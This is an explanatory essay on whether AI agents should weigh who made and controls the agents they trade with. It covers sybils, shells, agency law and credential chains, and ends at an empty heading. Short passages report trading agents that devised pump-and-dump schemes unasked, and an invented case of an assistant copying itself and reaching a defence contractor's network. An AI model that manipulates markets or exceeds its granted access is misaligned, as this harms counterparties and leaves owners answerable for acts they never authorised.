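# Counterparty provenance: whether AI agents should weigh who made the agents they deal with, and why

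## How AI agents come to face proxies, shells and sybils

Counterparty provenance means who made the other party to a deal, who controls it, and for what purpose. It has become a practical concern because of AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, negotiate and take other actions with little step-by-step human direction. An agent that orders parts or collects product reviews will often be dealing with another agent, which a single maker may have created in an afternoon along with a hundred like it. Merchants have long had to think about middlemen, letterbox companies and fake reviewers, but agents make false fronts much easier to set up.

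### The agent economy

Most agents today consist of a large language model with some software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that makes such a system an agent. The model plans a step, the software carries it out using its tools, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. An agent with access to a means of payment can shop. The agent economy is the buying, selling and hiring that agents do with businesses and one another.

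Shopping by AI agents has arrived sooner than the payments industry expected. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, that the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had brought "a bit of a turning point". Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, cite more than 75 million reported transactions in a recent 30-day period on x402, a payment system for agents.

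Two programs that nobody has connected in advance need a protocol, a shared set of rules, before they can trade. Agents use A2A (Agent2Agent) to find and message each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send tasks. Over 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects an agent to outside tools and data, and *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that it has over 110 million downloads a month. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries of agents' identities and reputations.

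Payment has the most competing protocols. With x402, a server answers a request for a paid page or service by stating its terms, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The body that now looks after x402 has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google (Linux Foundation, 2026). Jiang and colleagues describe three other protocols. MPP (Machine Payments Protocol) runs a similar exchange of challenge, credential and receipt for any method of payment. AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) uses signed mandates to record what the user has allowed the agent to buy. ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) takes an agent through a merchant's existing checkout with a payment token that works only at that merchant, has a spending limit and expires on a set date. Google's UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol) covers everything from product search to order tracking, though *Explaining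 UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported only 26 adopting sites in September. *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses.

These protocols mostly handle one agent or one payment at a time. A signature can show that an agent card is genuine without showing how many other cards the same owner has published. The payment protocols also have flaws in how they handle payments. Jiang and colleagues checked x402, MPP, ACP and AP2 with an automated prover and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Individually valid steps can result in a payment or delivery that does not match what the user authorised.

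How much this matters depends on where the agent works. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that two agents can count on sharing. Inside one organisation, trust rests on provenance, since the same body runs every agent. Where several organisations agree to common rules, trust rests on that arrangement. On the open internet, nobody vouches for anyone. From talks with companies in mid-2026, they found that most business agents still worked inside their own organisations or dealt with customers under tight restrictions, while consumers' agents had begun to appear as customers. The open market between strangers' agents is therefore young, and much of the reasoning about it goes beyond the evidence.

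### Why one more agent costs almost nothing

A firm can add a selling agent by starting the same program again, whereas adding a salesman means finding a person. Reid and colleagues note that one specification can run as many instances, each with its own context and each behaving as a distinct entity. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. That number is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier.

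An agent that wants a programmable account on Ethereum must pay a fee, counted in units called gas. Xia and colleagues cite measurements of 381,489 gas to create a simple account of this kind, compared with 21,000 for an ordinary transfer. Fifty such accounts therefore cost about as much as 900 transfers, and many agents don't need one. Running an agent uses computing power with every message, so fifty long negotiations use far more than one, but the maker can drop the other forty-nine as soon as one goes well.

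Ordinary commerce relies on the assumption that one name means one party. That assumption can fail for AI agents because they can be copied. Two agents with the same model and name may serve different users, which is why Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat the instance as the unit that may deserve its own treatment. Fifty agents with different names may also all serve one user. Arbel and colleagues use a pair of twins to show why the difference matters to the law. If Anna and Betty care nothing for each other, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two parties. But if each is happy as long as either one prospers, they will shift blame and assets between them as it suits them, and the law has to treat them as one. Copies of an agent can be related in either way, and other parties can't tell which from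 the names.

A trader who cheats under a lasting name risks losing customers or being sued. An agent's name can disappear after a single sale, and Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not deter the agent. A name that lasts for years can also mislead, because the owner may have swapped the model and rewritten its instructions, so that a good record belongs, in effect, to a predecessor.

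Srinivasan (2026) describes the now common design in which a primary agent breaks a request into pieces and hands them to specialised sub-agents, often from different companies. An agent that operates under one name may therefore rely on products from half a dozen firms.

Several layers of people and software are involved in a single offer from an AI agent. A developer trains the model. A maker creates or configures the particular agent, writing its instructions and choosing its tools; the maker may be a person, a company or another agent. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. Sub-agents do parts of the work, and each has its own developer and maker. The principal can also be several parties. Chan and colleagues point out that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review it and the corporation that employs them could each bear some responsibility.

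Logs can identify an agent's developer without showing who launched it, as an invented story in Arbel and colleagues' article illustrates. A householder lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs record approval by "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which identifies only the developer, Anthropic. A customer, a rival service or a criminal could have launched the build, and the small agents that probed the routers no longer exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends recording how authority passed through a chain of agents, as well as what each agent did.

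### Proxies, shells and sybils

A proxy is an agent that deals on behalf of someone else, who may be hidden. Roberts describes a Mastercard promotional video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to run a social media campaign, including buying the images, the music and a script. A musician who sees only an agent asking for a licence cannot tell whether her song will advertise granola or a political candidate. If she knew, she might charge more or refuse. Most proxies are harmless, and a principal can have decent reasons for staying private.

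A shell is a company or agent identity with few assets that keeps its owner hidden or out of reach. Shells can be legal. Arbel and colleagues point out that many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Delaware's certificate of formation requires little more than a registered office and a registered agent, who receives legal papers. Suppose a company of this kind, with $500 in the bank, takes a deposit through its selling agent and never ships. The buyer has no practical way to recover the loss or punish the breach. Finding the owner may not help, because limited liability ordinarily protects owners from their company's debts.

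Sybils are identities that look independent but belong to one party. Chan and colleagues cite a man who obtained more than $10 million in royalties from the music service Spotify by generating songs automatically and creating fake accounts to stream them. The fraud worked because Spotify counted each account as a listener. Reid and colleagues write that sybils can distort any process that treats the number of agents as a signal, including votes, reviews, reputation scores and apparent agreement. In their example, an agent registers identities A, B and C and has all three report good dealings with a fourth identity, D, which it also controls. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals. Sybils do little harm where the number of identities doesn't affect the outcome, as when a buyer pays a posted price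 on delivery and the shop next door has the same owner.

One party can use proxies, shells and sybils together, which makes them easy to confuse, but fixing one problem doesn't fix the others. If every proxy named its principal, a buyer could still lose a deposit to a named company with no money. If a bank held every deposit until the goods arrived, the company's lack of money would matter much less, but three hundred reviews written by one party would still mislead buyers. Limiting each owner to one name would prevent those reviews, but the company would still have no money.

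### Maker, controller and purpose

Provenance covers three facts, and knowing one reveals less about the others than it might seem to. Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade in which suppliers provide ready-made agents to firms that could not build their own, sometimes sending engineers to adapt the agent to the client. A counterparty who recognises the supplier's work knows who made the agent but has learned nothing about the client who runs it.

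A buyer may know who controls an agent without knowing who made it. For example, a well-known retailer may stand behind every offer its agent sends, even though a contractor or another agent configured it. If the buyer is worried about recourse, the retailer's name is enough. Control can also change after an agent is made. Reid and colleagues count it as a sybil attack when an attacker compromises agents that belong to other people. Fifty such agents might have fifty different makers and fifty innocent principals but share one controller, and checking who built them would turn up nothing wrong with any of them.

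An anonymous owner could publish an agent's full instructions, including an order never to accept less than a set price. Readers would then know what the agent is for but not whose it is. But the maker's purpose is only a rough guide to what an agent will do. An agent's goals come from its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its accumulated memory, and Arbel and colleagues stress that no human fully controls the mixture. They cite trading agents that developed pump-and-dump schemes, driving up a price to sell at the top, though nobody had asked them to.

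Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an agent's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents by the goals they actually pursue. A perfect system of thin identification would reveal whom to sue, but not whether the agent's owner had built it to exploit the other side.

### Fifty sellers

In an invented case that combines these problems, a manufacturer of irrigation pumps needs 10,000 brass valves within six weeks. Its buying agent posts a request on an open market, where any agent may answer, and within an hour fifty selling agents have made offers. The buyer has dealt with none of them. Each has its own name, agent card and payment address, all less than a month old. Forty of them quote close to $20 a valve, ask for a 30 per cent deposit and use much the same wording. The other ten quote from $17 to $24 and have little in common.

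Suppose one owner runs the forty. Forty quotes near $20 look like a market price, when they are one seller's asking price repeated. The manufacturer may try to limit its risk by picking five sellers at random and ordering 2,000 valves from each. On average four of those five will belong to the same owner, and the chance that all five do is 31 per cent:

C(40,5) / C(50,5) = 658,008 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.31

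where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five sellers from n. At $20 a valve the deposits come to $60,000, of which $48,000 on average goes to a single party. If that party trades through shells, the money may be beyond recovery. Nor does every seller need to want the sale. A competing pump manufacturer could send one of the fifty agents as its proxy, and haggle only to learn how high the buyer will go.

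The offers may also have an innocent explanation. Forty separate valve distributors may have bought the same sales agent from the same supplier, kept its standard wording and deposit clause, and set similar prices because their wholesale costs are similar. The forty agents would then have one maker and forty controllers. When the offers arrive, the two situations look nearly the same to the buying agent. In the innocent one, a buyer who loses a deposit can pursue a separate distributor for each broken order, and one distributor's failure need not affect the others.

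## Deciding whether a counterparty's origin should count

The pump manufacturer's buying agent could treat all fifty sellers alike and choose on price, delivery date and specification, which would be sensible for many purchases. Suppose the manufacturer also needs a $40 box of rubber seals. Its agent pays by card in advance, a worker measures the seals on arrival, and the card company refunds the payment if they are the wrong size. The buyer can check the goods and undo the purchase, so it has little reason to ask who made the selling agent. The seller has been paid and hardly needs to know who sent the buying agent. The valve purchase is different because the buyer must pay a large deposit weeks before delivery and choose among offers that may nearly all come from one owner.

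### What origin shows about a deal

Knowing who stands behind an agent tells a trader whether there is recourse if the deal goes wrong. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people harmed by untraceable agents have none. How much this matters depends on how much the trader has at risk. If p is the chance that the seller defaults, D the deposit and r the share of it that the buyer could get back, the buyer's expected loss is

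p × (1 − r) × D

An order for 2,000 valves at $20 each carries a $12,000 deposit. Suppose one seller in twenty fails to deliver. If the buyer could recover 80 per cent of the deposit from an established distributor, its expected loss is $120, or 6 cents a valve. If it could recover nothing from a shell company, its expected loss is $600, or 30 cents a valve. The true gap is probably wider, since a seller whom no court can reach has less reason to deliver. Still, on these invented figures, a shell that charged a dollar less per valve would be the better bargain unless its chance of default were several times higher. If the buyer pays only after inspection, it has no deposit at risk and so no reason to consider origin on that account. Origin would still matter if a valve failed after six months in a field.

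Origin also shows whether several offers, reviews or votes are independent, which matters whenever a trader counts them or spreads an order among them. Two sellers need not have the same owner to be less than independent. If the errors in any two quotes have a correlation of ρ, then n quotes reveal as much about the market price as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Forty quotes from one owner have a correlation of 1 and count as a single quote. Forty honest distributors with the same sales software and the same wholesalers might have a correlation of 0.5, and their quotes would then be worth just under two independent ones. They would still spread the risk to the buyer's deposits. None of this affects the seals, where the buyer needs one box at a posted price.

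A month-old agent has no history of its own, but its maker may have one. Say a buyer expects one unknown seller in ten to default, and holds that view about as firmly as if it had watched ten sellers. It then learns that 8 of the last 20 agents from one seller's maker defaulted. Its estimate of the chance that this seller will default rises to (1 + 8) / (10 + 20), or 30 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that closely related instances of an AI system might share a reputation, as the earlier and later stages of one person's life do. The buyer's estimate is good only if the maker's agents resemble one another. The twenty agents may have worked for different clients who each wrote their own instructions, and one client may be to blame for all eight defaults. A maker's record also adds little when the buyer can inspect the goods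 before paying.

The remaining argument for weighing origin concerns what makers will create next. If buyers ignore origin, they reward people who make bad counterparties. Suppose a buyer chooses at random among an owner's names and ten other sellers. The owner wins one order in eleven with one name and four in five with forty. Hidden owners may also use proxies to make threats that they would not make openly. One small manufacturer cannot change these incentives by weighing origin. But a shopping assistant with millions of users applies much the same policy to all their purchases, and that policy could well decide whether forty names are worth setting up. The argument fails where concealment earns the maker nothing. If someone's forty online shops all deliver good seals and honour refunds, running them separately only adds work for the owner.

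### What goes wrong when everyone must say who they are

Disney is the best-known hidden buyer. In 1963 Walt Disney sent a small team to central Florida to find land for a new park. According to Florida Memory's *When Disney Came to Florida* (2014), he bought through nine front companies and by mid-1965 had acquired over 27,000 acres for just over $5 million, or about $185 an acre. The fronts included Tomahawk Properties and M.T. Lott Co., according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Disney used shell companies to start its Magic Kingdom* (2016). Disney's lawyer Bob Foster called himself Bob Price and flew home through St. Louis, which started a rumour that the aircraft maker McDonnell was the buyer.

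The Walt Disney Company reports that a nearby acre sold for $131,000 shortly after the announcement. The acre was worth that much only because the park was coming, so its price does not measure what secrecy saved. At that price the whole site would have cost about $3.6 billion, which nobody would have paid for swamp and brush. If the owners had known early on, Disney would more likely have paid a few times what it did or gone elsewhere.

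Economists call this difficulty the holdout problem. Suppose a developer values ten adjoining lots at $500,000 together and each owner would accept $40,000. A sale at $45,000 a lot would leave everyone better off. But each owner who learns of the plan can threaten to block it, and if all ten demand $55,000, the project fails. Kelly (2006), in *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law*, argues that secret buying agents solve this problem because owners who think they are selling a single lot ask roughly what it is worth to them. The agents often do not know whom they are buying for, so they cannot reveal it. Harvard bought fourteen parcels for $88 million this way. In West Palm Beach, two developers used twenty brokers to buy more than 300 parcels from 240 owners in nine months.

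Heather Lowe, a lawyer at the advocacy group Global Financial Integrity, told the Los Angeles Times that Disney had an unfair advantage because it knew more than the people it bought from. She is right that secrecy moved money from Florida landowners to Disney. Kelly's argument doesn't address this, because it concerns whether land goes to the buyer who values it most, not how buyer and seller share the gain. But no buyer tells a seller everything, and the pump manufacturer would be foolish to reveal that its production line will stop in six weeks without valves.

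The Florida sales differ from the valve order because a landowner who has the full price in hand has no deposit at risk and doesn't depend on the buyer's future conduct, so recourse hardly matters. The buyers' independence did matter, since one buyer using ten names suggests a large project rather than ordinary demand. David Koenig, who has written about the purchases, told the Los Angeles Times that they had to look like coincidence. Disney's case therefore supports a right to hide in deals that are complete once the money changes hands, but not for a seller who wants a deposit.

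Some principals are in danger if they are identified. A woman who has left a violent husband may want an agent to rent a flat without revealing her name to every letting agent in a city. A patient may not want a pharmacy's suppliers to learn about an illness. Hadfield and colleagues compare an agent's ID to a passport, which can reveal where its holder has been, and they warn about storing such data in central registries. They would let a counterparty confirm that an accountable person exists without learning who it is, and would release the name only through due process of law. This protects the tenant where courts are honest, but it does much less for a dissident whose government controls the courts and can demand the registry.

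Requiring a track record also shuts out newcomers. Every honest seller starts without one, and new sellers cannot earn one if all buyers insist on it. All fifty valve sellers have names less than a month old, so a rule against new names would leave the manufacturer with no valves. Such rules would benefit established sellers, who could raise their prices.

An agent can also weigh origin in ways nobody intended. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose lending algorithm never sees an applicant's race but rejects black applicants because it has learned to count addresses in poor neighbourhoods against them. Similarly, a buying agent that penalizes sellers for cheap hosting, new accounts or unfamiliar registries could refuse most traders from poor countries, even if nobody told it to consider nationality.

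### How the law treats hidden principals

Courts dealt with hidden principals long before AI agents existed. American law calls a principal undisclosed when the other side does not know the agent is acting for anyone, and unidentified when the other side knows there is a principal but not who it is. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that an agent for an undisclosed principal is personally liable on the contract unless the parties agree otherwise.

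The contract normally binds an undisclosed principal too. According to Lord Lloyd's 1994 summary, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*, both the undisclosed principal and the agent may sue and be sued on a contract that the agent made within its actual authority. Any defence that the other side has against the agent also works against the principal. The contract's terms can exclude undisclosed principals. Mr Justice Leggatt remarked in 2016 that the doctrine fits badly with the rest of English commercial law, which goes by what the parties showed each other rather than what one of them privately intended. He still regarded it as firmly established.

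A New York case shows how much concealment the rule allows. A paving company suspected that its competitor would refuse to quote it a price for asphalt blocks, so it gave a man named Booth the money to order them in his own name. The blocks were defective, and when the paving company sued, the competitor argued that it would never have sold to a rival. Cardozo (1914), in *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.*, found for the buyer. He reasoned that the seller had dealt with exactly the person it meant to deal with and had got whatever benefit it expected from Booth's "character and substance". Nobody had asked Booth whether he was buying for the rival, and he had not lied. If he had falsely denied it, the seller might have been entitled to cancel, but Cardozo did not decide that question.

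Section 6.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, covers that case. It lets the other side cancel if the agent falsely denied having a principal and the principal or agent had notice that the other side would have refused to deal with that principal. The seller therefore can't cancel under this rule if a buyer he hates merely kept quiet, or if the buyer lied but the seller would have sold to him anyway. Kelly notes that the previous Restatement expressly accepted that a buyer may withhold his identity to keep the seller from raising the price.

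English judges have drawn the line somewhat differently, by asking whether the deal was personal. legalguide.ie describes three cases. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a theatre had twice refused Said a ticket, so he had someone else buy one without giving his name. The theatre turned him away at the door, and the court held that he had no contract. In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), Dyster knew that Randall would never sell him a piece of land, so he bought it through an agent. The court enforced the sale because the buyer's identity made no material difference to the contract. In *Nash v Dix* (1898), the sellers of a Congregational chapel had already turned down a Roman Catholic committee. Nash agreed to buy the chapel and planned to resell it to the committee at a profit of £100. The judge thought it irrelevant that Nash knew of the sellers' reluctance, provided he was buying on his own account. Refusing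 a particular buyer therefore achieves little when the goods can be resold, because that buyer can pay a middleman to get them.

Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, offers an economic explanation for such rules. Disputes over an agent's contracts resemble accidents, and the law tends to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it with the least effort or expense. When a principal is hidden, this favours making the person who cares about its identity ask. A seller who won't deal with a competitor knows this and can ask, whereas a buyer can't guess which of a hundred sellers would mind. An AI agent can ask in every negotiation with almost no effort. But the answers may not help, because an honest agent under orders to protect its principal will decline to say, and if most agents routinely decline, a refusal reveals nothing.

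Section 2.06 of the Restatement also prevents an undisclosed principal from relying on private limits that give an agent less authority than the other side would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. For example, a valve seller's owner might secretly forbid its representative to promise refunds above $1,000. The owner must still honour a promise of a full refund if a representative in that position would ordinarily have the power to make one.

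When a human agent contracts for a secret principal, the law makes the arrangement tolerable to the other side by holding the agent liable on the contract, along with the principal once identified. An AI agent cannot take on that liability. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and software agents are not at present persons whom a customer can sue. If the owner is also untraceable, the customer can sue neither agent nor principal. The old cases therefore justify dealing with an AI agent whose principal is secret when a named company or person has agreed to accept liability for it, but they are a poor guide when nobody has.

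### Does equal moral status mean equal bargaining weight?

Another objection to weighing origin comes from moral philosophy. If an AI agent could suffer, treating it worse because of who made it might seem unjust. A being has moral status if it counts in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination ("ontogeny" is the way a being came about) gives equal moral status to two beings that have the same functionality and conscious experience and "differ only in how they came into existence". Most people already accept this for humans, and even opponents of cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it widely agreed that the AI systems of their day had no moral status. By 2023, Bostrom and Shulman considered it "not obvious" whether present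 or near-term systems were conscious to some degree.

The principle is plausible, but it still permits caution in trade. A bank can refuse a stranger an unsecured loan without implying that the stranger's pain matters less than the bank manager's. Likewise, if an agent built to take deposits and vanish can suffer, its suffering counts as much as that of an identical agent with an honest maker, but a buyer may still refuse to pay it a deposit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that origin can change what particular people owe, since parents have duties to their own child that they do not have to someone else's identical child, and the creators of an AI mind may have special duties to it. Bostrom and Shulman add that two beings with the same status may deserve different treatment because their interests differ or because somebody made a promise to one of them.

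Voting is a harder case, because there equal status normally does bring an equal say. If a town of 1,000 voters were about to reject a proposal by 600 votes to 400, a supporter who could make 201 copies of herself, each with a vote, could get it passed by 601 to 600. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that humans with this ability would change their constitutions so that elections were not decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". One remedy they mention is to make the creator share her one vote with her copies, which would keep the count at 600 to 400. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans who could reproduce as fast, and conclude that a rule that passes this test may be acceptable for digital minds too.

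Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. They suggest that copies made illegally in bulk might be given less political power than similar minds with a different origin, partly to remove the incentive to make them. The same argument supports refusing to reward an owner of forty sales agents, but it does more harm when applied to votes, because the copies did not choose to exist and each would have 1/202 of a vote despite having the same moral status as its neighbours. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, who has much the same mind and interests as an ordinary adult and lives under laws and market rules, but cannot vote, own property or make binding contracts of her own accord. Regulating the creation of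 copies looks fairer than making them and then discounting their votes, though it does not help copies that already exist.

It helps to separate the worth of each mind from the number of minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or many minds might have a stronger claim in total. Copying a mind strengthens only the total claim. One can accept that every copy counts equally and still object to letting the maker decide how many copies there are.

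Bargaining weight, the share of a deal's gains that a party can expect, is less closely tied to moral status than a vote is. Suppose a buyer and seller evenly split a $100 gain from a sale. If the seller sends forty agents and the buyer agrees to equal shares for all forty-one participants, the buyer's share falls from $50 to $2.44, though the goods are the same and the seller's side has contributed nothing more. Ordinary bargaining avoids this because the split depends largely on what each side could do instead. A buyer with ten other offers can insist on a lower price whoever the seller is.

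That method has its own defect. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a social contract weighted by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to those who want to help the weak. But equal weights may not be acceptable to powerful parties who could do well without an agreement. Which worry should prevail depends on what the parties are dividing. A seller of valves doesn't deserve a higher price for having a richer inner life. Public support, however, exists to meet needs, so a large population of copies would have a real claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if rapidly multiplying digital minds had an equal right to a basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. They mention requiring would-be creators to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs, so that whoever decides to make the copies also pays to support them.

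Giving AI systems rights could make their origin matter less in trade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take power. An agent with savings would have something to lose, and a customer could claim against it without finding its maker. But the savings would have to be substantial. Hadfield and colleagues point out that owners might use an agent's legal personhood to shift their own liabilities onto it. A maker could do this by giving each of its agents legal personhood but only $500, leaving customers with little to recover.

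## Finding out who made and controls an agent

A buyer that weighs a seller's origin should put little trust in the seller's own account of it, because anyone can type a respectable distributor's name into an agent card. The buyer needs a credential, a digitally signed statement about the seller that the buyer can check for itself.

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a particular message and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show who that holder is, so their identity has to be established some other way.

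### Checking a chain of authority

Suppose one of the fifty valve sellers works for an honest distributor called Harlow Brass. Harlow's sales director signs a grant that lets the company's main sales agent sell brass valves worth up to $500,000 until the end of the month. The main agent starts a sub-agent to deal with the pump manufacturer and signs a second, narrower grant: brass valves, this buyer only, up to $250,000, for one hour. The sub-agent offers 10,000 valves for $200,000 and attaches both grants. The manufacturer's buying agent then makes six checks:

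1. It sends the sub-agent a random number to sign. Only the holder of the key named in the second grant can do this, so a stranger who has copied the grants cannot use them.
2. It confirms that the main agent signed the second grant and the director signed the first.
3. It compares the offer with the second grant, and the second grant with the first. A sale of $200,000 fits within a limit of $250,000, which fits within $500,000.
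4. It checks that neither grant has expired.
5. It asks whether anyone has revoked either grant.
6. It decides whether the key at the top of the chain really belongs to Harlow's director.

The third check applies a rule that *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) writes as

scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ)

where DG is a delegation grant and ⊆ means "is contained in". An agent may pass on all its powers or fewer, but never more. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the verifier starts from the last grant and works back to the first, checking signature, scope and revocation at each step. It may not rely on the result of an earlier check. If the director cancelled the main agent's grant ten minutes ago, the sub-agent's grant fails too, although nobody has touched it.

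Checking for revocation requires a list that somebody keeps up to date and every buyer can reach. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, mostly avoids the need for one by using grants that last less than an hour. A thief who steals a key has little time to use it, but an owner who notices the theft can only wait for the grant to expire. That seems a fair trade-off when agents are buying web pages, but it is a poor one when a buyer is about to pay a $60,000 deposit, because the payment takes only seconds and could go through before the grant expires.

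The containment rule also has a gap, because it compares a sub-agent with its parent but not with the parent's other sub-agents. Harlow's main agent could start ten sub-agents with a limit of $250,000 each. Every grant would pass, but together the sub-agents could sell $2.5 million worth of valves on an authority of $500,000. Somebody also has to keep a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one design that tracks budgets and past actions for this kind of purpose. The survey also points out that a language model may have chosen the limits. Cryptography can stop a sub-agent from widening a limit but can't verify that the limit was sensible.

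Most of this is still only research designs. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several agents back to a human principal in a way everyone along the chain could verify. OAuth 2.0, which people use to give one online service access to their account at another, assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once. Agents break both assumptions. The crude workaround is to let the agent use its owner's login, but then the other side can't tell the agent from its owner.

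### What the main proposals prove

The proposals for identifying agents differ mainly in what they attach to the agent's key. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. The ID they propose belongs to an instance, roughly a single chat session, and combines a unique identifier with other information that may help the other side, such as safety tests, past incidents, the name of the company running the system, or links to the instances that created this one.

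For such an ID to be verifiable, the system has to prevent anyone from changing an ID on its way to the buyer, inventing one in someone else's name, or attaching a genuine one to the wrong instance. A verifiable ID proves which instance the buyer is dealing with and what the ID's writer has stated about it, but the buyer still has to trust the writer. The ID need not name the user, and Chan and colleagues think naming the user may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. They would still let agents without IDs use online services, perhaps at a slower rate.

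The wider agent infrastructure that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025 includes what they call identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. The linked party need not be the user. It could be an insurer that has agreed to take responsibility for some of the agent's actions, and a buyer worried about a deposit might well prefer a solvent insurer to an unknown owner's name.

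South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how to do this with OpenID Connect, a system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent carries three signed tokens. The first identifies the user and the second describes the agent. The user signs the third, which states that this agent may act for this user, within what limits and until when. It also refers to the other two, for example by a digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody can reuse it for a different agent. Together the tokens prove that the other party is an AI agent, that a particular user sent it, and that it has permission for what it is doing. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent could exchange such tokens before settling a patient's claim, to check that neither is an impostor.

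Writing the limits is harder than signing them. Software can easily enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder and not another, but it can't reliably enforce an order to keep "sensitive data" private, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context. South and colleagues propose having a language model turn the user's plain instructions into exact rules about things such as folders and websites, which the user then approves.

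None of these tokens proves which program is running. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to provide that proof and to tie each agent to a liable human, which they say registries such as ERC-8004 do not do. The agent checks its operator's biometric data before it will act, and a blockchain records which verified owner it belongs to. Its identifier is in effect a fingerprint of its program code. When it meets another party, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the program now running is the one on record. The other party can verify this in milliseconds without seeing the private information behind the proof. But many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers, and a proof about the program would not cover that model.

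Business buyers will often care more about a company's name than a person's. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI, a code that identifies companies and other legal bodies, and the vLEI, a digitally verifiable version. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes Agent Mandate Credentials, which would let an agent prove which organisation it works for and what that organisation has authorised. The pump manufacturer would learn that Harlow Brass exists as a legal entity and that the agent speaks for it, but not whether Harlow has any money, since a shell company can have an LEI too. GLEIF also expects firms to create agents for single tasks and to issue and cancel their credentials "on the fly", which will be awkward if an outside body must approve each one.

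Card networks and banks call their own versions "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks must make. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots. In one, Visa and the payment firms BILL and Billtrust let agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise the agent, which then has BILL complete the payment. In the other, an agent of the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. When the Hyundai Card agent asked to exchange currency, Kinexys's agent verified its identity and compared the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's agent could then make the trade, refer it to a person or refuse.

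These schemes solve a real problem for the payments industry, because fraud filters tend to flag a purchase that comes from a cloud server at 3 a.m., which is normal for an agent. But both pilots prove only that a known customer's agent has permission for a payment the customer wants. In one the buyer has already approved the invoice, and in the other the bank already holds the customer's account. Daly considers them far from letting agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own, as the valve buyer's agent is trying to do. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent commerce still meets "hesitation every time the stakes get high enough to matter".

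### Proving that someone is accountable without naming them

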